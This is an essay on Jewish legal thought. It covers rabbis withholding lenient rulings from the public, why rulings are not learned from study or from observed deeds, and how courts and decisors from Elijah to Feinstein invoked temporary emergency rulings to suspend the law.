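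Ravitsky can see why Akiva would suppress either a ban on marrying into unlearned families or leniency about Samaritan food. The ban would have widened a bad split among Jews, which Akiva had known from the other side. He recalled that when he was unlearned himself he used to say, "Give me a scholar and I will bite him like a donkey." The leniency might have brought Jews and Samaritans closer than the rabbis wanted. On the leather, Ravitsky cites a commentary, the *Mishnah Rishonah*, which says Akiva did not want to expose Rabbi Eliezer to more criticism. The sages had already banned Rabbi Eliezer after a dispute about an oven, in which he took the lenient side. If so, Akiva kept silent to protect Rabbi Eliezer's reputation, not because of how people would behave.

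### Why write a secret down?

Anyone can now read Rav's private opinion, along with his reason for keeping it from the public. The editors of the Talmud included both without any sign of embarrassment. This is odd, because the academies could be severe about leaks. Rav Ami once expelled a student for revealing something that had been said in the study house twenty-two years earlier, with the words "this one reveals secrets". (Rashi thought that the secret was a piece of slander, so it may not have been a law at all.)

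Ravitsky offers two explanations. The editors may have assumed that the people from whom Rav hid the law would never study the passage. Or they may have thought that anyone who got as far as reading it had thereby joined the students who could be trusted with it. He admits that the first assumption is hard to reconcile with the rabbis' ambition to teach Torah to rich and poor alike. Rav's own education reflects that ambition. Rabbi Judah the Prince had ordered that nobody should teach in the market, but Rabbi Hiyya taught Rav and another nephew there anyway, citing a verse about wisdom crying aloud in the street.

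The traveller with his purse raises the same problem more sharply. Rabbi Yitzhak only hinted that there was another way to get the money home. If the sages expected only scholars to hear them, he had no reason to withhold it. Perhaps he thought any law might reach any Jew, and so only hinted, and the editors then explained his hint as they would any other unclear statement. Or perhaps he and the sages before him did tell their students about carrying the purse less than four cubits at a time, and the editors recorded what those students knew. The second explanation makes everyone consistent, but it relies on lessons of which we have no record. The first assumes only that the editors were curious, which the rest of the Talmud amply confirms.

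Neither assumption about readers still holds. On 15 May 2026, My Jewish Learning sent its newsletter subscribers, who did not have to be anyone's students, a plain-English guide to Hullin 15 that included both Rav's leniency and his worry about the less scrupulous members of his audience.

### The charge of deceit

One objection, raised in a Torah In Motion essay, is that we cannot trust anything rabbis tell us if they are not fully truthful with us. The essay's answer is that a ruling is a response to a particular questioner, and that two people can rightly get different answers from the same authority. A teacher who speaks to a crowd cannot learn their circumstances or stop them from hearing what they want to hear. For a similar reason, the Mishnah does not allow a teacher to expound the sexual prohibitions to even three students at once. The Talmud explains that while he is busy with one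 of them, the other two will discuss the subject between themselves and permit something forbidden.

This is a good defence of leaving a subject out of a lecture, but a weaker defence of what Rav did. The answers about the pot of milk in a strict household differed because the households had different needs. Two men who both forgot the Sabbath and boiled lentils have the same needs, yet in Rav's town one ate them and the other did not, depending on where they had heard the law. Rav was responding to what the crowd might do, and the second man went without his lentils whether or not he would have done it himself.

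Nobody preserved Rav's exact words in the lecture, and Rav Hanan's report does not show whether he also lied. If Rav said that Rabbi Judah forbids the food until the Sabbath is over, he told the truth but left something out. If he said that this was the law, he told people something he did not believe.

Rabbis sometimes gave reasons they did not hold. Rabbi Ishmael asked Rabbi Joshua on a journey why the sages had forbidden cheese made by gentiles. Rabbi Joshua said that gentiles curdle it with the stomach of an improperly slaughtered animal. Rabbi Ishmael refuted this reason and then a second one, and Rabbi Joshua changed the subject to the correct reading of a verse in the Song of Songs. According to the Babylonian Talmud, the real concern was that a snake might have left venom in the milk. The decree was new, and the sages in Palestine kept the reason for a new decree to themselves for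 twelve months, in case someone disagreed with the reason and made light of the decree. The scholar Saul Lieberman, whom Ravitsky quotes, concluded that the sages sometimes gave formal reasons instead of the real ones to get people to accept an ordinance.

In contrast to Rav's approach, another saying in the Talmud supports not mentioning a prohibition: "Leave the people of Israel alone; better that they err unwittingly than deliberately." If a rabbi is sure that people will go on doing something whatever he tells them, a warning will only make them guiltier. There is some kindness in this, but the rabbi is deciding for them that they would not have listened, and a person who would have stopped if she had known never gets the chance.

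Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi, rejects all such reasoning for present-day decisors. In *Jewish Law, but We Do Not Rule That Way Publicly*, an exchange on his website, a listener to his lectures objects to his claim that a decisor is a technical expert with no duty to educate the public. The listener points out that a rabbi will sharpen his own knife on a festival and tell everyone else that it is forbidden. Abraham replies that a decisor may not lie even when lying would help. In his view, the Talmud had the authority to determine that a law should not be taught, and a rabbi may once have had it in his own town, but a decisor today has only his knowledge of the law, and an incorrect ruling he gives for a good purpose is still incorrect.

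Abraham also thinks lying works badly. Maimonides praised concealment in the introduction to his philosophical *Guide*, and scholars have argued ever since about what he believed, because any of his statements might hide his real view. And now that decisors' answers circulate online, someone will always discover the lie.

This argument is strongest against a rabbi who gives one answer as the law but believes another. It is weaker against a rabbi who declines to discuss a leniency with strangers, since he says nothing false. According to the listener, Abraham proposed in the lectures that the rabbi instead present all the opinions and let the ordinary person choose among them according to the pressure he feels. The listener finds it strange to let pressure decide the law. If Rav had told the whole crowd about both Rabbi Meir and Rabbi Judah, hungry people would almost always have chosen Rabbi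 Meir's opinion. Those who had really forgotten it was the Sabbath would have been entitled to do so, but others might have falsely claimed to have forgotten, as the sages had already seen people do with their pots.

Torah In Motion complains that books of Jewish law in English tend to give the strictest opinion without much nuance, and that some put the lenient opinions in Hebrew footnotes for the learned. This compromise looks a lot like Rav's. The author would prefer not to translate detailed legal works, and to send people with practical questions to their own rabbi. The footnotes keep the lenient opinions from English readers only as long as those readers can't easily translate them, and Abraham's website already publishes machine translations of his Hebrew answers into English.

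## Why study and reported deeds do not settle practice

The rabbis taught that nobody should take practical law from what a scholar says while studying, or from what people saw him do, until he says that he means it for practice. Someone who reads today that Rav let his students eat the lentils therefore cannot conclude from this alone that he may eat his own. By this standard, Rav Nehemya also had no ruling to act on when he worked out Rava's opinion by watching a knife.

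### A dispute about a bequest

The rule comes up in an argument about inheritance in Sefaria's *Bava Batra 130b*. Most of the early rabbis held that a man cannot change the Torah's order of inheritance by declaring a different heir, but Rabbi Yohanan ben Beroka let a father leave his estate to whichever of his sons he chose, apart from the firstborn's double share. Two later rabbis, Zerika and Abba, agreed that Judah the Prince had sided with him. Rabbi Zerika reported that Judah had said so as a statement of law, and Rabbi Abba that he had ruled so in an actual case. The editors explain that Rabbi Zerika trusted a stated law more, while Rabbi Abba trusted a decided case more.

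They then quote an early teaching from outside the Mishnah that seems to rule out both. A person may not derive the law from study or from a deed until the sages tell him that it is "law for practice" (*halakha le-ma'aseh*). If he asks and they tell him this, he may act on it, provided that he does not compare.

The editors found the last condition, which bars comparing one case to another, baffling because rabbis compare cases throughout the Torah. The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Batra 130a-b* (2017) reports that Meir Abulafia thought they obviously must, since no law book can contain every situation. Rav Ashi resolved the difficulty by limiting the condition to animals with a wound that will kill them within twelve months, whose meat is forbidden. Cutting an organ on one side may kill an animal while cutting it on the other may not, so a ruling on one wound cannot be applied to another.

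Rav Ashi left the rest of the teaching as it was, and Rabbi Yohanan applied it to his own students. Rabbi Asi asked him whether the students should act when he told them, "This is the law." Rabbi Yohanan said they should wait until he told them it was law for practice.

OU Torah's *Bava Basra* gives two readings of the phrase "law for practice." On the first, the sages must say that they intend the law for practical use. On the second, they must be answering a practical question that the person has asked them. The second reading is easier on ordinary people, because a woman who brings a rabbi her pot of milk receives law for practice by asking about a real pot, whether or not he uses the words.

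The text may be faulty. Menachem Meiri, a thirteenth-century commentator, noted that earlier authorities quoted it with *talmid*, "student", where the printed Talmud has *talmud*, "study". My Jewish Learning's *Bava Batra 130* finds this version attractive because rabbis in the Talmud constantly follow one another's stated opinions without any such label, and because a scribe could easily confuse the two letters. The warning would then be against relying on a student who had not fully examined the matter. This may well be the original wording, but the difficulty about study would remain, since Rabbi Yohanan told Rabbi Asi to wait even when the master himself had stated the law.

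### Rava's instructions

Rava told two of his students, Rav Pappa and Rav Huna son of Rav Yehoshua, what to do if they came across a written verdict of his and saw an objection to it. While he was alive, they were not to tear it up until they had come to see him. He would tell them his reason if he had a good one, and otherwise withdraw the verdict. After his death they were not to tear it up, because he might have had an answer. They were also not to learn from it, because, in the translation printed in My Jewish Learning's *Wise Fridays* (2009), "a judge must be guided only by that which his eyes see".

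It is not quite clear which verdicts Rava meant. If the second half of his instruction still concerns verdicts to which the students object, he was only telling them not to follow a dead teacher against their own judgment. If it covers everything he left in writing, nobody could learn law from any verdict of a judge who has died, and later rabbis clearly did not follow that rule. The narrower meaning also fits his reason better, since a student who sees a flaw but rules the same way is relying on what Rava saw instead of what he sees himself.

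Two medieval Spanish commentators, the Ran and the Ritva, took the saying about the judge's eyes to mean that a judge may decide a second case as he sees fit, even if it resembles the first in every respect. Jewish Virtual Library's *Ma'aseh*, an encyclopaedia article on incidents as a source of law, connects this with the fact that a verdict was not fully final even for the people it concerned. Under the original law, either party could reopen a case by bringing new evidence. Courts had to make the parties declare beforehand that they had none, because otherwise litigation might never have ended.

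Leaving the verdict intact also seems fair to anyone who relied on it. A man who won a field under it would presumably keep the field, even though Rav Pappa would not award another field on the same grounds.

### The gardeners' spades

What a scholar says in the study hall is an unreliable guide to practice because he is trying out arguments. He may call one opinion more reasonable than another without considering everything that would matter if someone were about to act on it. This is harmless while nobody acts on what he says, but a judge who makes the same mistake can wrongly take someone's property or tell a family they may eat forbidden meat. Rabbis therefore took more care when deciding cases than when discussing them.

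A scholar has to be careful when he acts, but an onlooker may not know what he was being careful about. Rashbam, a twelfth-century French commentator, pointed out that a student who watches his teacher act cannot know all the facts of the case. The Ritva added that the teacher may have been making an emergency ruling meant only for that moment. Court decisions are also hard to learn from because, as Washofsky explains in *Taking Precedent Seriously*, Talmudic law does not generally require judges to give their reasons. Observers have to guess them, and Rashbam thought that people often guessed wrong.

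They guessed wrong about Rav in a case in tractate Bava Metzia. Some gardeners left their spades with an old woman every day after work. One day they left them with one of the gardeners instead. He heard a wedding and wanted to join in, so he gave the spades to the old woman, and they were stolen. The other gardeners demanded compensation, but Rav ruled that the man did not have to pay.

From this people concluded that, in Rav's opinion, anyone looking after another person's property may hand it to someone else without becoming liable for what happens to it. They reasoned that the keeper had given the property to a competent adult. OU Torah's *Bava Metzia* reports that they even extended the rule to a paid keeper who hands the goods to an unpaid one, although an unpaid keeper has less of a duty to guard them. Rabbi Yohanan disagreed and held the keeper liable, because the owner can say that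 he did not want his property in a stranger's hands.

Rav Hisda then explained that Rav had never stated the rule, and that people had inferred it from his ruling about the spades. Rav let the gardener off because his friends had regularly left their spades with this woman, so they could hardly claim that they did not trust her. If she had been a stranger to them, Rav too would have made him pay.

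A witness could have watched the gardener hand over the spades and heard every word in court, yet misunderstood the ruling, because it depended on what the gardeners had done on other days. The witness might have known what they had done and thought it too ordinary to mention, so observing more closely would not easily prevent the error. Rav Hisda corrected the error because he knew the facts of the case and could compare them with the rule people had drawn from it.

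### Sitting up for the Shema

The rabbis did learn law from deeds, and much of the Mishnah depends on what they learned. On the Sabbath, the Mishnah allows people to block up a window and to measure a piece of cloth or a ritual bath. It then recalls an occasion in the time of Rabbi Zadok's father when people did such things, and adds that the sages learned from it that these acts are permitted. The Mishnah also lets a wife write her own divorce document, so long as her husband gets the witnesses' signatures on it. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the sages derived this from a case about a debt in a village near Jerusalem, where they had ruled that witnesses need only sign the bond and do not have to write it.

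The Talmud also has a maxim that a deed is weighty, or weightier than words. Rashbam saw the sense in this too. A teacher who acts on his opinion shows how sure he is of it. According to the Dafyomi Advancement Forum's English outline of the Palestinian Talmud, however, all agree there that one does not learn from an incident. That would be hard to reconcile with the Mishnah, where sages draw law from incidents, unless "one" means a bystander. Unlike a bystander, those sages could ask about the facts and argue over what followed from them.

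Bystanders still learned from what they saw rabbis do, and at least one rabbi changed his behaviour because of it. The school of Shammai required people to recline when reciting the evening Shema, while the school of Hillel allowed any position. Rabbi Ishmael was once reclining at a meal with Rabbi Eleazar ben Azariah, who was sitting up. When the time came for the Shema, Rabbi Eleazar reclined and Rabbi Ishmael sat up. Rabbi Eleazar complained that his friend always did the opposite of what he did.

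In the translation published by Posen Library, Rabbi Ishmael replied that he had followed Hillel and Rabbi Eleazar had followed Shammai. He added that he was afraid the students would establish the law for generations to come based on what they saw. Hillel's rule allowed him to remain lying down, but the students had just watched Rabbi Eleazar lie down. If both rabbis had recited the Shema in that position, the students would probably have concluded that everyone must, so Rabbi Ishmael changed his position to prevent that mistake.

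So Rabbi Ishmael did not expect the warning in Bava Batra to keep his students from treating his posture as law. He could have told them that it was not law for practice. Perhaps he thought they would remember what they saw better than what he said about it, or that people who heard about the meal from them would never hear the explanation.

### Reading other people's answers

A responsum seems to solve these problems. The correspondent has asked and will act on the answer, and the decisor usually records the facts and often his reasons. The Jewish Virtual Library therefore treats responsa as fully meeting the Talmud's condition. Jacob Moelin, a leading German rabbi around 1400, wrote that one can learn more from responsa than from codes, because the codifiers were not deciding a concrete case. According to a nineteenth-century responsum in the collection *Meshiv Davar*, a decisor gets more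 help from heaven with a practical question than with a theoretical one. Most authorities have preferred a responsum to a code when the two conflict.

But Bava Batra requires that the person asked, and someone who reads the answer three centuries later did not ask. He is better off than the people who heard about the spades, because the decisor has written down the facts he thought important. The reader still cannot learn a fact that both correspondents took for granted. One scholar whom Washofsky quotes ranks responsa lower than Moelin did, treating them as expressions of opinion with the same weight as any other legal source.

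Abraham, the son of Maimonides, thought that the Talmud includes so many cases to train scholars in weighing their opinions, and that nobody should simply apply the outcome of one to a new matter. Asher ben Yehiel, another medieval authority, held that a judge who ruled without knowing what his predecessors had said must defer to them once he learns of it. But a judge who knows their view and can support his own with evidence that his contemporaries accept may contradict them on anything the Talmud has not settled.

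In theory, then, past rulings are evidence of the law and no later judge has to follow them. Washofsky doubts that decisors work this way. He argues that when the recognised authorities agree on a point, their consensus works as precedent and limits what a later rabbi can decide. His argument is persuasive, because a rabbi who departs from the consensus still needs people to accept his ruling. It also means that a ruling may become binding because rabbis repeat it, although Rava, taken literally, would have had them judge each case afresh.

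### How a ruling turns into a rule

In *From Rulings to Rules*, the Talmud scholar Yehuda Brandes (2018) traces a similar change within the Talmud and the handbooks that followed it. He argues that rabbis at first settled the disputes of earlier sages one at a time. In the third century, from the time of Rabbi Yohanan, they began to use general rules about whose opinion to follow. This is the same Rabbi Yohanan who would not let Rabbi Asi act on a bare statement of law. People found such rules useful and wanted more of them, so they came to treat some statements about single cases as rules too.

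One of the statements was Rava's, that the law follows Resh Lakish, Rabbi Yohanan's colleague and frequent opponent, "in these three" matters. All three come from a single chapter of the tractate Yevamot. The tractate Hullin discusses whether soft sinews that will later harden count as flesh when they cover an animal's broken thighbone, which would make the meat permitted. Rabbi Yohanan said that they do. Hullin cites Rava's remark as proof that the law must follow Rabbi Yohanan, because this dispute is not one of the three. This treats Rava's list as a general rule that the law goes against Resh Lakish in all his other disputes with Rabbi Yohanan.

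The Tosafot noticed that Rava himself sides with Resh Lakish on another subject, and found this very hard to explain. Brandes argues that Rava was only summing up one chapter. The Ritva had earlier argued that such rules describe what usually happens, so nobody should derive anything from them, even where they list their exceptions. Both explanations account for the contradiction, but Brandes's also explains why all three matters are in the same chapter, which would be unlikely if Rava had been surveying every dispute between the two men.

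The handbooks went further in treating narrow rulings as general rules. The Talmud says that the law follows Rabbi Elazar "regarding bills of divorce", but Rashi warned that this applies only to one point, that the witnesses who see the document handed over are the ones who give it force. The statement that the law follows Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel "regarding torn animals" also settled only one question about fatal defects. Brandes cites a responsum by David Feldman, from a collection printed in Ukraine in 1884, about a cherry pit found in a chicken's body cavity. Feldman considered deciding the case by Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel's opinion, on the ground that "torn animals" covers the whole subject, although fatal defects are the one subject on which Rav Ashi said that nobody may reason from case to case.

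## Elijah's sacrifice and the Sabbath rider: suspending the law for an hour

The Ritva warned that a student who copies what his teacher does may be copying an emergency ruling (*hora'at sha'ah*, literally "a ruling of the hour"). A rabbi who makes such a ruling accepts that the law forbids the act but tells people to do it anyway, for the time being. He therefore has to explain himself, or people will mistake what he did for the law.

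### Fire on Mount Carmel

The rabbis' model was the prophet Elijah. In the ninth century BCE, under King Ahab and his wife Jezebel, many people in the northern kingdom of Israel worshipped the Phoenician god Baal. In Biblia's English text of *1 Kings 18:17–40*, Elijah has Ahab gather the people and 450 prophets of Baal on Mount Carmel, and asks the people how long they will go on limping between two opinions. He proposes that each side lay a bull on wood without lighting it and see which god sends fire. Fire falls on Elijah's bull, and the people acknowledge his God.

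Elijah broke Torah law when he sacrificed a bull on Mount Carmel. Once the Temple stood in Jerusalem, sacrificing anywhere else was forbidden and punishable by *karet*, being cut off by God. The Torah also forbids people to obey a prophet who orders them to break it. Yuter's essay on emergency powers in Jewish law, *Hora'at Sha'ah* (2001), explains that the rabbis did not consider Elijah an offender, because they saw his sacrifice as an emergency measure and not an attempt to abolish the law.

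Maimonides set out the conditions in Foundations of the Torah, a part of his code. If an established prophet orders people to break a commandment temporarily, they must obey. If he says that God has abolished the commandment permanently, he is a false prophet and a court must execute him. Nobody may follow an order to worship idols, even briefly and whatever wonders the prophet works. The notes to *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 9*, which contains these rules, quote Maimonides's explanation that our intellect, which sees that such a message is false, is more reliable than our eyes, which see only the miracle.

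Maimonides also imagines the people asking Elijah how he can break the rule against sacrificing outside the Temple. Elijah would answer that the rule still holds and that he is making an exception for that day alone. According to the notes, Maimonides seems to oblige people to ask this question in the introduction to his commentary on the Mishnah. They then hear the rule and the exception together, so they cannot take Elijah's act as permission to build altars at home.

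Once the prophet has answered, the people must obey. Maimonides describes a prophet who tells everyone on a Sabbath to light fires, forge weapons and go to war. A pious old man stays at home because he has never broken a commandment and thinks the army can manage without him. Maimonides holds that he deserves death at God's hand, since God commanded people to listen to prophets as well as to keep the Sabbath. But a prophet has no special authority to decide what the law is. If a thousand prophets like Elijah take one side of a legal question and a thousand and one sages take the other, the law follows the sages.

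### Can a court do the same?

By the time of the Talmud there were no prophets, so it mattered whether courts had any power to suspend the law. Rav Hisda thought rabbis could uproot a law of the Torah, but Rabbah, Abaye's teacher, disagreed. Hadran's *Yevamot 90* covers the second half of their argument, in which Rabbah rejects each of Rav Hisda's proofs.

One proof that the rabbis can override Torah law concerns a man who eats produce set aside for a priest and deliberately repays him with ritually impure food. By Torah law the priest owns what he has received, so if he uses it to betroth a woman, she is betrothed. One early opinion holds that the repayment is invalid. If so, the rabbis have cancelled a betrothal that the Torah recognises and let a married woman marry someone else. The reply is that the repayment stands, and the opinion means only that the man must pay again with pure food.

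Rav Hisda also had a list of rabbinic decrees that stop people from keeping a commandment. For example, the Torah commands Jews to hear a ram's horn on the New Year, but the rabbis banned blowing it when the day falls on a Sabbath, in case someone carries it through the street. Rabbah had already answered a similar proof by saying that "sit and do nothing" is different. Someone who does not blow the horn fails to perform a commandment but does nothing the Torah forbids. Rav Hisda admitted that this answer covered his whole list.

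The sages' power to tell people not to perform a commandment does not cover Elijah's sacrifice, which was a forbidden act. The Talmud replies that Deuteronomy specifically commands people to listen to a prophet. It then asks why sages should not have the same power, and answers that "safeguarding a matter is different". Elijah was trying to stop the people from worshipping idols.

This defence of Rabbah seems to allow a court to order a breach of the Torah after all, provided that it does so to protect the Torah. Rheins, in *Re-examining progressive halakhah*, holds that the dispute was decided in Rabbah's favour. But he thinks that the exceptions for safeguarding the law, for emergencies and for taking property away from its owner gave rabbis sweeping power of the kind Rav Hisda had claimed. On his reading, Joseph Karo even thought that Rav Hisda had won. What remains of Rabbah's position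 is that a court must be able to point to some danger to the law, and cannot permit what the Torah forbids simply because it would prefer a different rule.

The Tosafists, medieval commentators, asked how Elijah, a prophet with a message from God, could be a model for a rabbi, whose enactments are his own. Rheins reports that Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish authority, and others answered that a prophet who suspends a law also acts on his own authority, not by divine command. This is hard to reconcile with Maimonides' example of the prophet Elisha, who told Israel's army to cut down the good trees of Moab, against a law in Deuteronomy. According to the notes on Maimonides, Elisha did so because God had commanded it.

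The Tosafot also asked why Elijah had to be an established prophet if he could have suspended the law as the leading sage of his generation. According to Ohr Somayach's *Yevamot 90*, they answered that the sacrifice was justified only if fire was certain to come down, and only an established prophet could be sure of that. If he had broken the law and nothing had happened, he would have made matters much worse. This makes Elijah a poor precedent for a court, because judges who break the law to bring people back to it are never certain that doing so will work.

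### The man on the horse

Rav Hisda's last proof was about a court. Rabbi Eliezer ben Jacob had heard from his teachers that judges may flog and execute people whom the Torah would not punish, as long as they do it to protect the Torah and not to disregard it. In the days of the Greeks, a court had a man stoned for riding a horse on the Sabbath. A court also flogged a man for having sex with his wife under a fig tree, in public view. In both cases, Rabbi Eliezer said, the man did not deserve the punishment, but the times required it. The Talmud replies, as it did about Elijah, that safeguarding is different.

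Tractate Sanhedrin has the same passage. According to the notes to the Soncino translation, the punishments were irregular because riding on the Sabbath breaks only a rabbinic rule and no law prescribes flogging for what the husband did. Rashi explains that Jews had become very lax about their religion under Greek rule, and that courts took harsh measures to restore observance.

Normally it was very hard for a court to execute anyone. Even for the gravest breaches of the Sabbath, it needed two witnesses and a prior warning to the offender, according to My Jewish Learning's *Shabbat 6*. The Mishnah calls a high court murderous if it executes one person in seven years, and Rabbi Eleazar ben Azariah said the same of a court that does so once in seventy years.

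The warning also had to include the penalty, and nobody could have correctly warned the rider that he would die, because the law did not punish riding a horse with death. Other rabbis noticed the same difficulty in the Torah. In the Book of Numbers, the Israelites stone a man for gathering wood on the Sabbath. Yuter cites Rabbi Judah's conclusion that this must have been an emergency ruling, since no one could have warned the man of a penalty that even Moses did not know.

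My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 46* presents Rabbi Eliezer as making a radical claim and immediately qualifying it. He limits the judges' motive but does not say how lax people must have become before a court may act, or how many riders it may stone. His defence also does little for the rider. Rav's strict lecture only made an honest man wait for his lentils, but the rider lost his life because of what other people were doing on the Sabbath.

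In a third case, Simeon ben Shetach, a leading sage of the first century BCE, hanged eighty women in one day at Ashkelon. The Mishnah says that after a court stoned certain offenders, it hung up their bodies for a short time. Most sages held that this was done only to men, but Rabbi Eliezer (a different man from Rabbi Eliezer ben Jacob) cited Simeon as a precedent for hanging women. His colleagues answered that Simeon had hanged eighty women, although a court may not try even two capital cases on one day.

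Anyone who concluded from Simeon's case that courts may hang women would also have to conclude that they may try eighty people in one day. According to a note in the Soncino translation, the women were convicted of two kinds of witchcraft, and the sages meant that Simeon had acted illegally in an emergency. Maimonides adds that the witnesses did not undergo the required questioning, that nobody had warned the women, and that the testimony was unclear. Despite these irregularities, Rabbi Eliezer, a great scholar, tried to use the case as a precedent.

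### The doctor and the limb

Maimonides turned these stories into a general rule. In the chapter of his code on *Rabbinic Legislation*, he writes that any court may suspend even the words of the Torah as a temporary measure. If judges see that they must strengthen the faith, they may flog and punish people outside the law. They may also cancel a positive commandment or break a prohibition for a time, to bring many people back to religion or to save them from other sins. Just as a doctor amputates a hand or a foot so that the whole person may live, a court may have people break some commandments so that they will later keep them all. But the judges may not establish the measure as law for later generations.

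Maimonides compares a court that suspends a law to a doctor who amputates a foot to save the patient. The comparison fits Elijah, since Israel broke the law of sacrifices once and kept the rest of the Torah better afterwards. It fits the Sabbath rider less well, because the court gave up a person rather than a commandment, and the benefit went to other people. Maimonides supports the comparison with a saying that one should break one Sabbath for a man so that he may keep many, but the people executed in the Greek period and at Ashkelon could not keep any more Sabbaths. Amputation is also an odd comparison for a temporary measure, because it is permanent.

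The rest of the chapter gives rabbis a reason to rely on emergency rulings. A later court may not repeal a rabbinic decree that has spread throughout Israel, even if the reason for it has gone, unless it is greater than the earlier court both in wisdom and in the number of sages who support it. If the decree was a fence around Torah law, no later court may repeal it at all. Yet a lesser court may suspend either kind temporarily, because otherwise rabbinic decrees would be stricter than the Torah, which any court can suspend temporarily. So a rabbi who thinks an old decree has outlived its purpose cannot abolish it, and can only declare an emergency to suspend it.

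Maimonides puts great weight on how judges describe their rulings. The Torah forbids adding to its commandments or subtracting from them, and his example is chicken cooked in milk, which he thinks the Torah permits. A court that forbids it and claims the ban is Torah law has added to the Torah. If the court instead explains that the Torah permits chicken in milk and that the court is forbidding it by decree, to keep people from going on to beef or goat, it has only made a fence around the law. Chicken in milk is forbidden in both cases. The sages in Palestine who kept the reason for a new decree to themselves for a year would have had difficulty meeting this requirement.

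Maimonides also warns a court that has permitted two things against hurrying to permit a third. Yuter applies this to emergency rulings and thinks the reason is probably that frequent use of them would undermine the whole legal order. But the warning covers only permissions, and Maimonides gives no matching one to a court that has already flogged two people outside the law.

He sets a different restraint on punishments. His chapter on emergency powers lets judges flog a man on the strength of persistent rumours that he is sexually immoral, if he has no known enemies who might have started them. Judges may also confiscate property, excommunicate, imprison, and have a man bound and dragged along the ground. The chapter ends by telling the judge to do all this for the sake of heaven and not to take people's dignity lightly. This instruction probably adds little restraint, since even a bad judge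 would believe he was following it.

At the start of the same chapter, Maimonides explains that a judge in a property case could originally follow his own firm conviction about the truth, even without proof. As courts multiplied whose judges were not wise or upright enough, most Jewish courts agreed to require clear proof, so that an ignorant judge could not decide a case by saying he believed one of the parties. Courts thus stopped deciding property cases by conviction, but they kept the power to flog a man on a rumour.

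### Who may declare an emergency?

Jewish courts lost the legal right to execute anyone in the Roman period, as Posen Library's *Mishnah Sanhedrin* notes. In the Middle Ages some of them, above all in Spain, did so again and justified it by the emergency power. Sefaria's *Moed Katan No.1*, a study sheet, includes a Hebrew responsum explaining that courts which try capital cases in the decisor's day, where the king allows it, punish to safeguard the law. They are not acting under the law itself, because capital trials ended long ago. The practice had moved far from the case of the rider, since Rabbi Eliezer ben Jacob remembered single incidents, while the decisor was explaining what courts regularly did wherever a king permitted it.

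A court that acts by emergency power is also not bound by the ordinary rules of evidence. In his code, Karo allowed any court, even one whose judges lack the ancient ordination, to judge capital and financial cases without conclusive testimony if it sees that people are sinning wantonly. According to Yuter, Karo required the involvement of a leading rabbi or of the town's "seven good men", its lay council. Isserles added that such a local body has authority like that of the old high court.

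Yuter also describes a case that came before Joseph Colon, a leading authority in fifteenth-century Italy, in which an immodest woman was pregnant and people accused a rabbi or elder of being the father. Colon ruled that the court must not punish or shame him. He held that only the lay council, acting with the consent of a great rabbi, had the power to punish outside the law, and that a court should not use this power to make an example of one person. If Colon was right about this last point, it is difficult to see how any court could have been justified in stoning the Sabbath rider, who was one person punished as an example.

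Under his stricter rule about who may act, a council and a great rabbi can restrain each other, and an accused man has a better chance if both must agree that there is an emergency. But a leading rabbi and seven prominent citizens may share the same prejudices, and Jewish law has no higher court to hear an appeal. According to the notes on Maimonides, a court's advantage over a prophet is that it must meet and win a majority for the measure, while a prophet can act alone. The need for a majority gives some protection against one excitable judge, but not when the whole town is frightened.

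Maimonides' wording leaves it unclear whether all courts have this power or only the old high court. Yuter thinks Maimonides' practice answers the question, since he used the power himself in Egypt. In the daily service, the congregation prays the main prayer silently and the leader then repeats it aloud. Maimonides saw people, including scholars, chatting during the repetition or walking out, so he abolished it in his community. His son Abraham confirmed that he had done so.

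Michael Abraham, the Israeli rabbi who objects to decisors who lie, agrees that courts can still suspend a law for a time. In *Topics in Halakhic Thought*, a series of recorded lectures, he argues that a court doesn't need ancient ordination to do this, so long as the public recognises and accepts the court. In his view, the common claim that nobody today has the authority to change a rule of the Talmud applies only to changes based on disagreement with the Talmud, so a court is still free to respond to a real problem of its own time.

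Abraham requires judges to be honest about why they are suspending a law, and he applies this to women's testimony, which traditional law excludes in most cases. If a court thinks that excluding women now does serious harm to religious life, it may suspend the exclusion. If the judges actually think that the exclusion was always wrong, or no longer makes sense, they are disagreeing with the Talmud and may not present this as an emergency. The difference lies in the judges' reasons, so two courts could publish the same ruling in the same words and only one of them be acting properly.

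### Who ends one?

Elijah's emergency ended the same day, but most of the others had no obvious end, and Maimonides does not name anyone who must declare that the danger has passed. Menahem Elon, an Israeli judge and historian of Jewish law whom Yuter cites, describes emergency rulings as ad hoc responses to the conditions of a given time, but accepts that they may become a permanent part of the law. Rheins goes further and says that many did. His example is the decision to write down the Oral Torah, which has lasted some nineteen centuries.

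Abraham sees no contradiction in a suspension that never ends. He compares it to a dark slide laid over a clause of the law, which hides the clause without rewriting it. In each generation a court has to decide whether the need still exists, and keep or remove the slide accordingly. He also draws a comparison with a bill of divorce. A husband may not attach a condthat lasts for ever, because the couple would never be fully separated, but he may attach one that lasts three hundred years, although neither of them will live to see it end.

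The comparison shows that "temporary" can be a legal category even when it makes no practical difference. But unlike a three-hundred-year condition, which ends by itself, a suspension ends only when a court decides to end it. Courts rarely meet to review a practice that everyone is used to and no longer experiences as an emergency. For example, the twentieth-century decisor Ovadia Yosef insisted that Maimonides had abolished the repeated prayer only for his own time and place, but also reported that the repetition was universal practice except in Egypt, where people had followed Maimonides.

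Some decisors have tried to prevent this by announcing the emergency as they act. Moses Sofer, a leading opponent of religious reform in the early nineteenth century, once had to recite the blessing of thanks for surviving a danger. Strict law allowed him to say it at night, but Ashkenazi custom allowed it only when the Torah is read. He feared that people would take his example as permission to ignore custom, so before reciting it he told those present that he was making an emergency ruling.

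Sofer was breaking a custom, not a law, so he used the label for something less drastic than Maimonides had in mind. Moshe Feinstein used it similarly for the penitential prayers that Jews recite before the New Year, which by custom are not said before midnight. Feinstein found no law against saying them earlier, but he did not want to dismiss a custom with mystical roots, and he knew that people would not leave their homes so late. He therefore permitted an early service as an emergency ruling. Congregations that follow him need the same permission every autumn, because people still do not want to go out at midnight.

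Calling a strict rule an emergency measure can also end it. Because reformers were moving the reading platform away from the centre of the synagogue, Sofer had insisted that one should not pray in a synagogue without a central platform. Feinstein agreed that the platform belonged in the centre, but described Sofer's insistence as an emergency response to reform and ruled that a synagogue without a central platform is still valid. Sofer does not seem to have presented his rule as temporary. Rabbis had long read earlier decisions in this way. Maimonides disapproved of calculating the date of the messianic age, but excused the tenth-century authority Saadia Gaon for doing so because his community urgently needed hope.

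In most of these cases, a later scholar called the act an emergency measure, though the person who acted had not said so. This lets the scholar respect his predecessor without having to follow him. But it weakens the safeguard that Maimonides cared about most, since people who lived under the measure may never have heard that it was meant for an emergency.

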